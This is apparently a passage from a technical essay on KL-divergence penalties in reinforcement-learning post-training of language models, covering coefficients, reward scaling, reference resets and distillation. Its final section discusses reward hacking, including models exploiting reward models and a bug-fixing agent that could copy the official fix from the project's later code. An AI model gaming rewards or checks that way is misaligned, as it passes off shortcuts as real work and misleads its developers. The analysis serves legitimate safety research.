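InstructGPT's best coefficient was 10 to 20 times R1's, but its penalty was not necessarily 10 to 20 times as strong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that InstructGPT used the k1 estimator and DeepSeekMath used k3. The same coefficient can produce penalties of different strength under these two estimators.

The strength of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. R1-Zero's training divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation, while DeepSeek-V3.2 only subtracted the mean. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a problem half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the same β would be twice as strong in V3.2. InstructGPT's rewards came from a learned model, whose scores have no natural unit.

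Length normalization can make a larger difference. Suppose one program subtracts β times the sum of the per-token KLs from the reward, and another subtracts β times their average. For a 1,000-token response, the second penalty is one-thousandth of the first at the same β. *DeepSeekMath* puts GRPO's reward term and penalty inside the same average over tokens, so a response's length doesn't change their relative weight. The average still gives each token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one.

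The symbol β does not always denote a KL coefficient. In GLM-5's settings, β = 2 is a cutoff for mismatches between two pieces of software and has nothing to do with a reference model. According to Lambert, the training library Open Instruct uses a KL coefficient of 0.05 in the loss, but he also shows a run from the same library with β = 0, so a library's default is weak evidence about any particular model.

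### KL toward other models

Developers who drop the penalty usually still limit the difference between the policy in training and the one that generated the samples. Lambert argues that for agents this difference now causes more failures than drift from the starting model. Long agent tasks, older samples, and mismatches between the generation and training software all increase it. In TMax, training became more unstable beyond 10 assistant turns, but the problem did not appear with fewer than 5.

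GLM-5's cutoff handles the software mismatch by ignoring a token if the two programs' probabilities for it differ by more than a factor of 2. DeepSeek-V3.2 discards a whole response if it scored below its group's average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. Like clipping, these limits don't keep the final model close to the original one.

More recently, developers have also used KL divergence to combine several models into one. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as math and coding, then trained a single model to match them on text it wrote itself. The loss is the reverse KL from that model to more than ten specialists. DeepSeek computed it over the whole vocabulary at each token because estimates from sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. The formula resembles the usual penalty, but it pulls the model toward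 policies that reinforcement learning has already changed.

GLM-5's training ended with a similar stage. Zhipu found that training for one goal after another gradually weakened skills learned earlier, so it used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers to recover them. Keeping the KL term, which Zhipu had removed from reasoning training, might have reduced this loss, but earlier studies found no consistent benefit from penalizing KL only on the new task's prompts.

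Nemotron 3 Ultra's version comes closest to a penalty on other prompts. NVIDIA used specialist teachers for some areas and a copy of the model from before this stage for the rest. On prompts from those remaining areas, the model receives no new reward and is trained only to match its earlier self, which works as a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. However, NVIDIA found that teachers with very different training could not be combined effectively, and suspects that the student's text was too unlike the teachers' training data for their predictions to be useful. A reference model could have the same problem when a policy reaches states unlike those in the reference's training data.

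### Resetting the reference

Developers can also keep the penalty but update its reference during training. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. At step 10,300, for example, the penalty measured only how far the policy had moved since step 10,000, and it did not apply to earlier departures from the original model.

The effect is easy to calculate if each stage reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second does the same to the result, and so on, so after K stages

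π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( K · r(y) / β ).

K stages at coefficient β, each using the previous stage's policy as its reference, have the same optimal policy as a single stage at β/K. For example, fourteen stages at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one stage at about β = 0.07.

The earlier event has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With a fixed reference and β = 1, its probability rises to only 2.7 in a million. With resets, its odds grow 2.7-fold at every stage, and its probability reaches 55% after 14 stages. No single stage has a KL above 0.13 nats, and the 14 KLs add up to 0.29 nats, but the KL between the final policy and the original is 6.9 nats. A developer who watched only the KL to the current reference would think the policy was tightly constrained throughout.

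R1-Zero's KL coefficient was so small that even a fixed reference would have done little to stop a well-rewarded change. Resetting the reference matters more when the penalty is strong, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend combining the two in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study how quickly a policy can learn the best response when the base model already produces it fairly often. They name ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's models as examples of training with resets.

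A basic policy gradient algorithm can provably make the best response extremely rare before learning to favor it. In the construction used for the proof, the base model gives the best response a probability of at least one sixth, and expected reward rises throughout the early phase even as that probability collapses. To see how this can begin, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and the remaining probability is spread over thousands of responses with no reward. The policy samples the second-best response more often, so its score rises faster, and the best response loses probability even though the average reward improves.

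A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent the collapse. For the policy to get within a small distance of the maximum reward, the penalty must be about as small as that distance. A penalty that weak counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become very rare. With resets, each stage can use a penalty strong enough to keep the policy from losing good responses, and the policy can still reach the maximum reward over successive stages. The proof that this works efficiently assumes a simplified model in which only the last layer's weights change.

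In this theory, the penalty helps the policy move far from the base model without losing good responses along the way. A developer who wants the penalty to preserve the base model's behavior has the opposite aim. The two aims call for different reference models, and if a report mentions a KL penalty but doesn't describe resets, readers can't tell which aim the penalty served.

This may also explain why two descriptions of the Kimi models seem to conflict. Lambert reports that the recent recipes have no reference policy, while Huang and colleagues treat earlier Kimi methods as implicitly resetting the reference policy, because the loss in those methods compares each new policy with the most recent one. In both descriptions, the reinforcement learning objective does not tie the policy to the model it started from.

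### Whether closeness to a known model still helps safety

One argument for the penalty is that people understand the starting model better than whatever training might turn it into. The starting model learned from human writing, and its developers have had time to test it. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to exploit their rewards, and a policy that stays near a language model's usual behavior seems less likely to do so. Gradual updates may help for a similar reason, since they mostly strengthen actions the policy already takes. A drastic shortcut that never appears in the samples earns no reward, so training doesn't directly reinforce it.

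The main objection to the penalty is that it constrains wording more than plans. It discourages gibberish, but a model can describe a plan to cheat in fluent prose where each sentence is a likely continuation of the last. The simulated glucose controller and Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher both went wrong despite a KL penalty or budget.

Large runs give the objection some support. DeepSeek kept most of the first stage's settings in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. It used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. NVIDIA saw larger models exploit weaknesses in its reward models more often, so it trained a larger reward model.

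Lambert argues that developers need the penalty less now because automatic checkers are much harder to exploit than learned reward models. This is plausible for math answers, but agents have more ways to cheat. When NVIDIA trained a model to fix software bugs, it had to delete later versions of the code from each test environment and block commands that could download them, so that the agent could not copy the official fix. Programmers routinely look through a project's history, so a KL penalty would probably have done little to discourage the agent from doing the same.

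Models trained without the penalty still stay somewhat close to the starting model. Most token choices barely changed in models trained with DAPO, and training on a model's own output tends to limit forgetting. But this closeness is a by-product of the training method. The model can move further away if developers train for longer or on tasks that reward less familiar behavior, and without a penalty or a cap, nothing in the objective counteracts that.

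Developers can also be less sure now of what the starting model has learned. Before reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on large numbers of responses and agent transcripts written by other AI models, including DeepSeek's, Zhipu's and OpenAI's. A reference like this imitates systems that had already been through reinforcement learning, so a policy that stays close to it is not necessarily close to human behavior. The penalty would also preserve any shortcuts that those systems had learned and NVIDIA's filters had missed.
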